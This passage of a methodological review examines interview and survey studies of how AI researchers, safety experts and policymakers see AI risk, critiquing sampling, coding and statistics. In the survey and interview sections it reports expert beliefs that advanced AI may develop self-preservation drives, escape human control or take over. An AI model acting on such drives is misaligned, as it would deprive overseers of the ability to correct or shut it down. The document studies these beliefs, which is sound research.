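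Stated interest was a poor predictor of later action. None of the 12 people who reported doing something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Seven had said no when asked about working on it, and the other five had given no answer. The groups are small enough that this could be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that someone who says they might be interested plans to act.

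The project also aimed to persuade. Gates recommended the transcripts to people doing outreach with AI researchers, and the team hoped readers would forward its website, which lists common objections and replies, to technical researchers. In a separate pilot, Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety worked best. Gates reported that the 28 participating researchers preferred technical readings written for a machine learning audience. Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offers calls and reading material to machine learning researchers who want to work on safety.

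### Does an interviewer who argues learn less?

The neuroscientist's transcript shows the main drawback of arguing. When asked an open question about the risks of AI, the neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely than AI to make society collapse. About twenty minutes later, after hearing about the AI chief executive, the neuroscientist responded to the alignment argument with "I completely agree". Anyone who read only that answer would think the alignment problem was one of the neuroscientist's own worries. Potter and Hepburn's schoolteacher similarly repeated an interviewer's idea.

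The neuroscientist also agreed, but for a different reason. Gates had argued that human values are technically difficult to write down, while the neuroscientist doubted that a society, or even a single company, could ever agree on what the AI should aim for. At the end, the neuroscientist said that the interview had not changed their mind about anything. This is consistent with their agreement, because someone can accept an argument about a distant technology without changing how much they worry about it.

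But arguing also brought out things that a more passive interviewer would probably have missed. The neuroscientist had doubted that bigger versions of existing systems would lead to general AI. Gates objected that DeepMind and OpenAI had achieved results Gates would not have expected. The neuroscientist granted this but remained sceptical, then admitted that building such systems was not the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response".

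Gates argued much less in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), held on 2 February. Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher who already knew people in AI safety, talked at length, while Gates mostly asked for clarification and offered to discuss the answers at the end. Duvenaud shared the common worry that machines will escape human control. He also feared that governments could create a permanent dictatorship, with or without AI, and wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk about this more. Neither of Gates's two arguments covers that danger, and Duvenaud might not have raised it if the interview had opened with them.

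Open questions worked well with Duvenaud because he had thought about the subject for years. Most respondents, as Gates said in the Stanford talk, had not thought about the world 50 years ahead, so an interviewer who only asks questions will get little from them on AGI. An argument at least gives them something to react to. An interviewer who argues learns less about what people believed beforehand and more about their reasons and how easily they change their minds. Gates could still learn something about their earlier beliefs by asking the open questions first. However, Gates pushed some people harder than others and did not ask everyone the same questions, so the later answers are difficult to compare.

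### Interviews with people who were already worried

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them were at least somewhat convinced that AI posed an existential risk, which most took to mean a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. McLean could therefore take this premise for granted and ask how things might go wrong, what would help and what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. McLean asked them, for example, to imagine that the movement had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how, which a researcher who thought the risk far-fetched would have struggled to do.

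The respondents disagreed about much beyond the shared premise. Seven accepted to some degree the familiar story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time with some modifications, while four expected something quite different. Respondents criticized their own movement for, among other things, relying too much on theory, being insular, and supporting the leading AI companies in a way that sped up their race. McLean had expected less opposition to the standard views.

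McLean's figures, like those of Lee and colleagues, count only people who brought a view up, so the other eight had not necessarily rejected the takeover story. McLean chose respondents for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority and how easy they were to reach, and lists other limits, including that the questions changed over time and people understood them differently. Many respondents criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was influential in the early history of AI safety, but nobody from the institute was available to reply. For these reasons, comparing McLean's seven out of 17 with Gates's 55 out of 97 can't show how much more worried safety experts are than other researchers.

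McLean also asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others. This is sensible in a small community where people read each other's work, because otherwise 17 interviews might yield a few influential opinions repeated many times. But the answers may differ from the beliefs people act on, which often take their colleagues' opinions into account.

### From interviews to a survey

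The Gates interviews were also the basis for a questionnaire in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a study of why experts differed so widely on AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements that people could rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part.

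Because the statements came from interviews, they reflected objections researchers had really made. But the researchers had made those objections in response to Gates. For example, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" makes most sense as a reply to the argument about instrumental incentives. Misuse was not among the statements, although 17 of Gates's respondents had called it the bigger problem. When Field's survey let people answer in their own words, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk came from corporations using AI unethically.

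Field found that respondents who agreed with some statements tended to agree with certain others, and describes two views of AI, one as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

| Statement, shortened | View | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Tool | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% |
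| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

These are clusters of beliefs, not two camps of people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak. The percentages also show that many people mixed the two views. If 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have thought both. Someone who believes the danger is real but exaggerated by campaigners could reasonably hold both views.

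Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety: the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans), instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

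| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Only 21 per cent of participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract describes this as the share who had "heard of" it. Some were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms, and 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

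People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. It is just as plausible that the worry comes first, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Part of the pattern also comes from safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried. People can also hold a belief without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence".

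Unlike Gates, Field tested persuasion with a comparison group. After rating the statements, each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect.

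Gates and Field measured different things, so their results don't show that an hour of conversation changes minds while five minutes of reading does not. Gates asked people to look back and judge whether the interview had affected them, while Field compared people's ratings before and after the reading. Someone could truthfully tell Gates that the interview had a lasting effect and still rate each of Field's statements the same as before. To find out whether the conversation itself was persuasive, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to an interviewer who argues, an interviewer who only asks questions, or no interview, and have somebody else collect the same ratings from all of them before and several months after.

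## Why do frontier AI company staff and academics answer differently?

In August and September 2025, Field followed up that survey with 25 interviews about whether AI will automate AI research. An AI that could do this research might build a better AI, which would build a better one still, a process called an intelligence explosion. Most interviewees at frontier AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) call this an "epistemic divide" in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

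The reason for the divide affects how much weight outsiders should give each side. Company staff may have seen evidence that academics lack. Alternatively, people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take jobs at these companies, or each workplace may encourage its own view.

### Who took part, and what they were asked

Field's team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed (14 per cent). The team found seven of the 25 through literature searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came through snowball sampling and contacts at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Field asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

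Field's sample was larger than those of two earlier interview studies of the same question. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* is based on interviews with eight researchers, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* on interviews with five. Those studies focused on forecasts and bottlenecks, while Field also asked interviewees about risk and their colleagues' views.

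| Group | People | View of the path to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff of frontier AI companies | 7 research scientists | Mostly clear |
| Former staff of these companies | 4 research scientists | Mixed |
| Academics | 3 professors, 1 postdoctoral fellow, 5 PhD students | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Others | 2 researchers at large technology companies, 1 startup founder, 2 people at nonprofits | Mostly major obstacles |

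The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had 14 core questions about how AI might automate research, what organisations would do with such systems, and what the risks were. One of the first questions was how participants expected AI to accelerate AI research in the coming years, which assumes that it will. Field told participants that they were speaking for themselves and not necessarily for their employers, and let them review their quotations. He kept them anonymous by default, but the published appendix names one PhD student's university.

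Only Field read the transcripts for themes. The team gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time to classify people's positions, such as whether they saw a clear path. No second person coded the interviews, so intercoder agreement is unknown.

The sample prompt in the paper also included the type of organisation each participant worked for. This is a weakness because the main finding compares types of organisation. Claude might have interpreted ambiguous answers according to what company researchers or academics usually think. The team could test this fairly easily by deleting that line and rerunning the prompts, although some participants would still reveal their workplace by mentioning it.

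### A narrower disagreement than it sounds

Seventeen participants described much the same future, in which AI tools would first speed up programming, then take over parts of a research project, and finally run whole projects by themselves. The participants disagreed about whether existing methods would get that far. Field (2026) reports in a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 21 people clearly addressed this question, and 12 of them expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers.

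One company researcher argued that a model that is very good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". A PhD student objected that language models could not produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking, so there would be little to train a model on. Fifteen participants, including believers and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

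Some people did not fit the pattern. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A company researcher criticised the "all or nothing" picture, in which self-improvement suddenly starts working, and expected gradual change. Even the PhD student who doubted that language models could have groundbreaking ideas expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

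Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than humans could understand or control it. However, people in 16 interviews expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed such doubts but still ranked the risk among the worst. That is reasonable if they thought explosive growth was unlikely but would be disastrous, or if they expected even slower automation to cause trouble.

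The interview probably increased the figure of 20. Many participants had already worked on related subjects, and they had spent much of an hour discussing automated research before Field asked how it compared with other risks. If Field had started by asking them to list the main dangers of AI, some might not have mentioned automated research.

Participants also generally said that their colleagues shared their views. Field et al. take this as a sign that the answers reflect broader institutional positions. This is weak evidence, because people tend to talk to colleagues who agree with them and to overestimate how widely others share their opinions.

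### The arithmetic of small samples

Even if the 25 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the share who held a view among all researchers could be quite different from the share in the sample. Wilson's formula is a standard way to calculate a 95 per cent interval for a small sample:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For 20 people out of 25, p is 0.80, and the formula gives (0.877 ± 0.175) / 1.154, or about 61 to 91 per cent. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share.

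The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out any bias from the 157 invited researchers who did not take part, or from Field's search for people who had already thought about the subject. Nobody knows how much these affected the result, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that six of the seven company researchers (86 per cent) and four of the nine academics (44 per cent) saw a clear path. If the workplace made no difference and the ten "clear path" answers were distributed at random among the 16 people, at least six would go to company researchers about 12 per cent of the time. A gap of that size could therefore easily be chance. A study would need roughly 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 70 per cent against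 50 per cent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many interviewees expected companies not to release models that can do AI research. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. According to the body, only 20 clearly addressed the question, of whom 10 expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers.

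Most of the difference seems to come from the people with mixed answers, whom Field's essay describes as expecting a hybrid, in which companies might sell a weaker version and keep the strongest model for themselves. Counting them as expecting internal use gives 10 + 6 = 16 people. The seventeenth could be someone Claude classed as having no clear position, or someone Field counted separately when reading for themes. The number 17 could also be a mistake, since it appears in the paper for two other findings.

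Adding the two groups together is questionable. According to the paper, three of the six said it would depend on the company, and Claude's instructions put "uncertain" and "conditional" answers in the same category. Someone who thinks Meta will publish its models but OpenAI won't is predicting something different from someone who expects every company to hold back its best model. The safest statement is that 10 of the 25 clearly expected internal use and four clearly expected public release.

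The abstract exaggerates in other places too. It lists the concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it came up in only six interviews. The abstract also says that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting. The body says that five clearly preferred such measures to "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response. Others may have favoured transparency measures without preferring them to red lines, but the paper gives no count to support "almost all".

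### Is the divide really between companies and universities?

Field's earlier survey did not find the same divide, which suggests that working in industry does not make people expect rapid progress. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
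| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |

In Field's survey, academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while safety researchers answered differently. The survey had fewer than 20 respondents from industry and did not distinguish frontier companies from other employers. Frontier staff may therefore differ from academics while the rest of the industry does not. But the company researchers in the interviews may also have resembled the survey's safety researchers, especially if Field met many of them through MATS. The paper does not report how each participant was recruited.

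The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a much larger project that repeatedly asks the same experts for forecasts about AI, suggests something similar. According to an automatically generated summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the differences between computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy experts were statistically small. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders. The leaders of frontier companies may therefore hold more unusual views than industry researchers in general.

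Geography may matter as well. A professor at a Chinese university told Field that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was far off, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. A PhD student contrasted European attitudes with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". These are impressions from two people, but if they are right, part of the divide is between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. Seniority may also affect the answers, since more than half of the academics were PhD students and none of the company researchers were.

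### Company staff have seen more

Researchers at frontier companies use models months before anyone else and see which experiments work. A former company researcher thought this was the main reason for the divide. The researcher said people inside the companies remembered what AI had been like two and four years earlier, along with the arguments for why progress would stop, "and they just turned out to be false".

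However, the evidence that company researchers mentioned to Field was often public. Two of them cited METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of task AI can complete on its own, measured by the time a person would need. One used METR's figures to plan ahead, assuming that this length doubled about every four months and that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away. Five doublings multiply the length by 32, which implies a starting point of about an hour and a quarter and puts 40-hour tasks 20 months away, in spring 2027. An academic could do the same calculation, so the disagreement is over whether to trust the trend, and people who have watched earlier objections fail at first hand might well trust it more.

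The companies have since published more of their own evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing measurements of how AI was speeding up its research, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, which fits the gradual path that most of Field's participants described. The report also calls humans "still central", and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) adds that safety monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named, so the harder step of automating ideas was still largely to come.

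In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's published figures to argue that AI is progressing much more slowly in real research than benchmarks and popular forecasts imply. OpenAI itself warned that some of the improvement in its figures might come from changes in which tasks researchers handed to agents. People can look at the same figures and still disagree, so access to evidence probably doesn't fully explain why company staff and academics answer differently, though a published summary is a poor substitute for working with the models every day.

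### Believers join the companies

Some company participants said that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies. This is plausible, since someone who expects AI to transform the world soon has a strong reason to work at the companies developing it. Field's essay adds that these companies offer enormous salaries and research budgets. A researcher who considers the idea far-fetched might prefer to stay at a university or work elsewhere in the industry.

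The interviews cannot show how much this contributes. Field began by asking what had brought people to their research, but the paper does not compare their beliefs before and after joining a company. Selection could also happen in universities, since students who find the idea of an intelligence explosion convincing may never apply for academic jobs. Academics would then be more sceptical even if nobody had changed their mind.

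### Each workplace rewards its own view

Company researchers told Field that their managers encouraged them to talk about automated research and its dangers. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. But more sceptical participants said that companies, which depend on investors, gain from exaggerating what their systems will soon be able to do.

The academics described the opposite pressure. One PhD student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work called scepticism part of academic culture: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A company researcher believed academics could lose funding for talking about an intelligence explosion, but this was a second-hand impression.

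Academics also have reasonable grounds for scepticism. AI researchers have often failed to keep their promises over the decades, and peer review exists to catch claims that go beyond the evidence. A university researcher who asks for proof of an intelligence explosion may be applying the same standard they apply to everything else. That standard becomes a problem if it stops people from studying the possibility at all. Academics seemed to be growing more willing to study it by 2026, when the ICLR conference hosted a workshop on AI that recursively improves itself.

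Rewards could affect what people say, what they believe, or both. An academic might privately take AI risk seriously but avoid mentioning it in grant applications. Promising anonymity should help interviewees say what they believe, but it does little about beliefs they have absorbed from colleagues over years of conversation.

Concern about automated research extended well beyond the people Field had interviewed. In the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that progress could accelerate beyond human control, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it down. Hype alone does not explain this very well, since a company that only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to want such tools.

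But the signatories were not defying their employers. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some employees apparently still saw a risk in signing. In a saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134 on 28 July, nearly a quarter. Because people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed with the statement.

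The personal comments published with it also varied in tone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google argued that if AI would be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduced it.

Knowing why people hold a view does not tell us whether it is correct. A researcher who joined an AI company because they expected rapid progress may still be right to expect it. Similarly, whether universities reward scepticism does not affect the strength of the PhD student's argument about recognising groundbreaking ideas.

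### What four former employees can show

Former employees have seen the inside of a company but no longer work there, so their views can help explain the divide. If it came purely from inside knowledge, they should still think like current staff, at least about anything they saw before leaving. They should drift towards the views of their new colleagues if it came purely from pressure at work.

The four people in Field's study had mixed views on whether the path was clear, so working at a frontier company doesn't always convince someone that it is. The former researcher who credited first-hand experience was still giving that explanation after leaving. We can't tell from these cases what usually happens.

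Percentages for such a small group mean very little. If two people out of four saw a clear path, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from about 15 to 85 per cent, even if the four were a random sample. Former staff are not a random sample of company researchers, since some leave because they no longer believe in what the company is doing. Others may still own shares or hope to return. What people say after resigning can be revealing, but only if we also know when and why they left and what they had said before.

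### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when people change jobs or see new evidence.

| | People who join a company | People who leave | Academics who get access to company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff have seen more** | Change their views after joining | Mostly keep their views | Move towards the staff's views |
| **Believers join** | Already held their views | Mostly keep them, unless losing them was the reason for leaving | Change little |
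| **Workplaces reward their own view** | Change their views after joining | Drift towards the views of their new workplace | Change little while their colleagues remain sceptical |

All three explanations could be true to some extent. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions over several years, and record where they worked and what they had access to. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is due to run monthly until 2028, could provide some of this data. One round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. The panel would help most if enough of its members moved between universities and frontier companies.

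Comparing employees within a company would also help. Some use unreleased models for research every day, while others hear the same messages from managers but rarely use those models. If only the first group expects rapid automation, the evidence they see probably matters more than company culture. Researchers could also score people's forecasts. Predicting faster progress isn't enough to show that staff know more. If they do, they should be more accurate on specific questions about the next six months, such as how often an agent will complete a four-hour task.

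Field's essay recommends that the US government set up a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies, so that officials can learn what the researchers expect independently of their employers' public statements. Such a programme could follow participants after they change jobs. It would also have to ask academics the same questions to find out why the two groups differ.

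## What do regulators and policymakers say, and for whom do they speak?

Field's proposal for anonymous interviews assumes that what company researchers believe may differ from what their employers announce. Officials, too, may have to explain a policy they privately doubt. *Chapter 3 Political Impartiality*, part of an online guide to the UK civil service, tells officials to explain and carry out their minister's policies with real commitment, whatever they think of them. They must also avoid saying anything that someone could quote as personal agreement or disagreement. An official who follows these rules can tell an interviewer what the government's AI policy is and why the minister chose it, but not whether they think it will work.

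Getting permission to talk can be difficult too. *civil servants speaking out*, from the same guide, describes a long-standing rule that officials could talk to the media if their managers and a press officer approved. The press officer often joined the conversation. Hansard (1994), the record of UK parliamentary debates, shows a minister agreeing that the civil service code barred officials even from surveys about their political and policy opinions. The Institute for Government's *An exchange of letters between the IfG and the government* shows that the subject is still contentious. In July 2025 the think tank complained to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to a Cabinet Office minister about the "chilling effect" of new guidance on speaking in public. The government replied in October that it had clarified the guidance.

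### What the interviewer may print

Companies may treat an official's remark as a signal of policy. If an official tells a researcher that a common safety test is nearly worthless, firms may expect the regulator to stop accepting it, even if the official was giving a personal opinion. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, tries to prevent such misunderstandings. Its researchers interviewed people outside the regulators for *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), but the article still carries a notice that the findings do not represent the regulators' views or policies.

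Interviewers and officials usually agree beforehand on how the interviewer may use the answers. "On the record" means the interviewer may publish the words with the speaker's name. "On background" usually means the words may appear with a vaguer description of the speaker, such as "an official at a federal agency". "Not for attribution" often means the same, though some people take one or the other to rule out direct quotation. Nothing said "off the record" should appear in print. Because usage varies, agreeing on the exact description is safer than relying on the label.

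How a report describes an interviewee also affects what readers can learn. Bird & Bird's *AI Act in progress* is an on-the-record interview from 2024 with Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act. Zenner called the Act's governance structure overly complex and regretted that "we" could not agree with the other lawmaking institutions on a single point of contact. Because readers know Zenner's job, they can tell that this is one negotiator's view of a compromise. If the interview had identified him only as "an EU policymaker", readers could have mistaken his view for that of someone who had to enforce the law.

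### Three interview studies

Few researchers have interviewed people who make AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines industry influence in the United States. *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* (Weichert, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers what technically trained policy staff knew about AI rules. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) is about synthetic media (images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly altered).

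| | Respondents | Date of interviews | Regulators among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A congressional staffer, a former staffer, and outside experts in the other 15 interviews | January–February 2024 | No |
| Weichert and colleagues | 15 scientists and engineers in policy-related roles, in US public bodies and nonprofits | Before October 2023 | Some agency staff, but no count of regulators |
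| Leibowicz | 10 government policymakers, plus 13 people from industry, media and civil society | Not given (published 2025) | Unclear; they worked on legislation, standards and other measures |

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, so lobbying that fails or leads to a good law does not count. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They asked each interviewee what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

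Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Most of the experts interviewed feared that company influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although public debate about capture often focuses on this. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy.

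Showing people a table probably raised some of these counts, since they could pick mechanisms they would not have thought of themselves. The counts also measure how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how well it works. An outside expert may know a lot about lobbying without knowing whether it changed an official's mind.

Weichert and colleagues recruited mainly from former members of a US science policy fellowship. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, but the paper analyses only the answers to one question, which asked whether people knew of any efforts to make AI development and use ethical and who was involved. Nine of the 15 interviewees could name specific documents. They named 21 in total, ten of which came from one person. A respondent from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes voluntary standards, hoped the agency would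 produce a framework for thinking about AI and apparently did not know that it had already published one.

The NIST respondent shows the risk of treating any employee as a spokesperson for an agency. The question tested awareness of policies, and someone can know many frameworks and still think the risks are small, so the answers are weak evidence of how dangerous these respondents thought AI was.

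Leibowicz's interviews come closer to safety-relevant beliefs. Five of the ten policymakers said synthetic media did more harm than good, two said the reverse, and three said neither. Of the seven industry respondents, two called it harmful on balance and two beneficial. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Leibowicz found the respondents through snowball sampling, only in North America and Europe.

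The interviewer's position may also have affected the answers. Leibowicz worked at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit partly funded by technology companies, and had led the two projects in which the other 13 respondents took part. Leibowicz argues that people were more open with a fellow practitioner. The policymakers were included partly because they might be more critical of the nonprofit's work. Some were blunt. One said that voluntary commitments were "all bogus", and another said that companies had two motives, making money and not breaking the law.

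### Hardly anyone has interviewed the regulators

Nobody appears to have published an interview study of staff at the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, or the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The evidence from US federal agencies comes mainly from the few employees in Weichert's sample.

*Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (The Alan Turing Institute, 2022) comes closest to a study of sector regulators' views on AI risk. It draws on interviews with staff at UK regulators of different sizes and remits. The government's Office for AI commissioned it, and a working group of regulators gave feedback throughout. The researchers investigated how ready regulators were for AI and whether they saw a need to share knowledge and resources. These questions are useful, but regulators have an obvious reason to tell a government-commissioned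 study that they need more capacity. The questions also differ from asking inspectors which AI failures seem likely and whether current rules would prevent them.

Other research examines regulators from the outside. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, startups, associations and civil society groups. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* uses laws and official documents to identify which national authorities would enforce the AI Act. A Delphi panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) rated the importance of adequate resources for the AI Office and national authorities at an average of 4.44 out of 5. None of these studies shows whether staff at those bodies think they can identify a dangerous model.

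### A survey of local officials

Surveys can reach far more officials than interviews. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses two surveys by a polling organisation, each with a separate random sample of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships. The first received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, and the second received 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

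The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The second sample was slightly more Republican than the first, so a change in party mix cannot explain the overall increase. Over the same year, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. But the two samples contained different people, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds or whether ChatGPT was the reason.

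Across both years, 83 per cent of respondents expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, and 53 per cent expected it to weaken US democracy. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. Support for regulation therefore depends on more than how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A Republican who expects the same harms as a Democrat may trust government less to prevent them. An interviewer could explore this by asking respondents why they support or oppose regulation.

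Local officials' views are also a poor substitute for those of national regulators. More than half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about AI's effect on international conflict. An interviewer might have learned whether they found the question unanswerable or had never considered it.

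### What state committees put in writing

Official reports show what policymakers were willing to publish together. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published any. For each area of life, such as health or education, it scored a report's discussion of benefits as 0 if absent, 1 if brief and 2 if substantial, and scored risks the same way. Government services received 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks. The reports described benefits for agriculture but no risks.

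The researchers also compared the reports with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from research on AI.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
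| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

Some state policymakers may worry about losing control of AI despite the result in the first row. The repository's documents set out to classify AI risks, so they naturally cover more of them, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Many committees also had a narrower task. Wisconsin's was about the workforce, and South Dakota's combined AI with children's access to the internet. Vermont's report dates from 2020, before most legislators had used a chatbot. A member who feared a loss of control might still have left it out because colleagues disagreed or because a state seemed unable to do anything about it.

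Committee reports are better evidence than surveys or interviews of what committees considered their responsibility. A survey can't show this because officials answer it alone and in confidence, and neither can an interview with one member, who may not represent the rest. Interviews would, however, be the best way to find out what a committee discussed and then dropped.

### Do officials follow their agency or the firms?

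If officials' beliefs about risk come from their agency's mandate, people at a consumer protection agency should worry about different things from people at an agency that promotes business, even when both deal with the same companies. If the beliefs come from the companies, officials' views should move closer to industry's as they spend more time with those companies.

Some evidence suggests that policymakers' mandates influence their views. One of Leibowicz's policymakers attributed a negative view of synthetic media to the "harm centric mindset" of past roles. As with researchers who join AI companies, though, the views may come first, since people who already worry about harm may choose jobs that involve preventing it. Weichert and colleagues found that experts mostly knew about policies within their own agency or field, although the NIST respondent was an exception. But knowing an agency's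 policies does not mean sharing its view of the danger.
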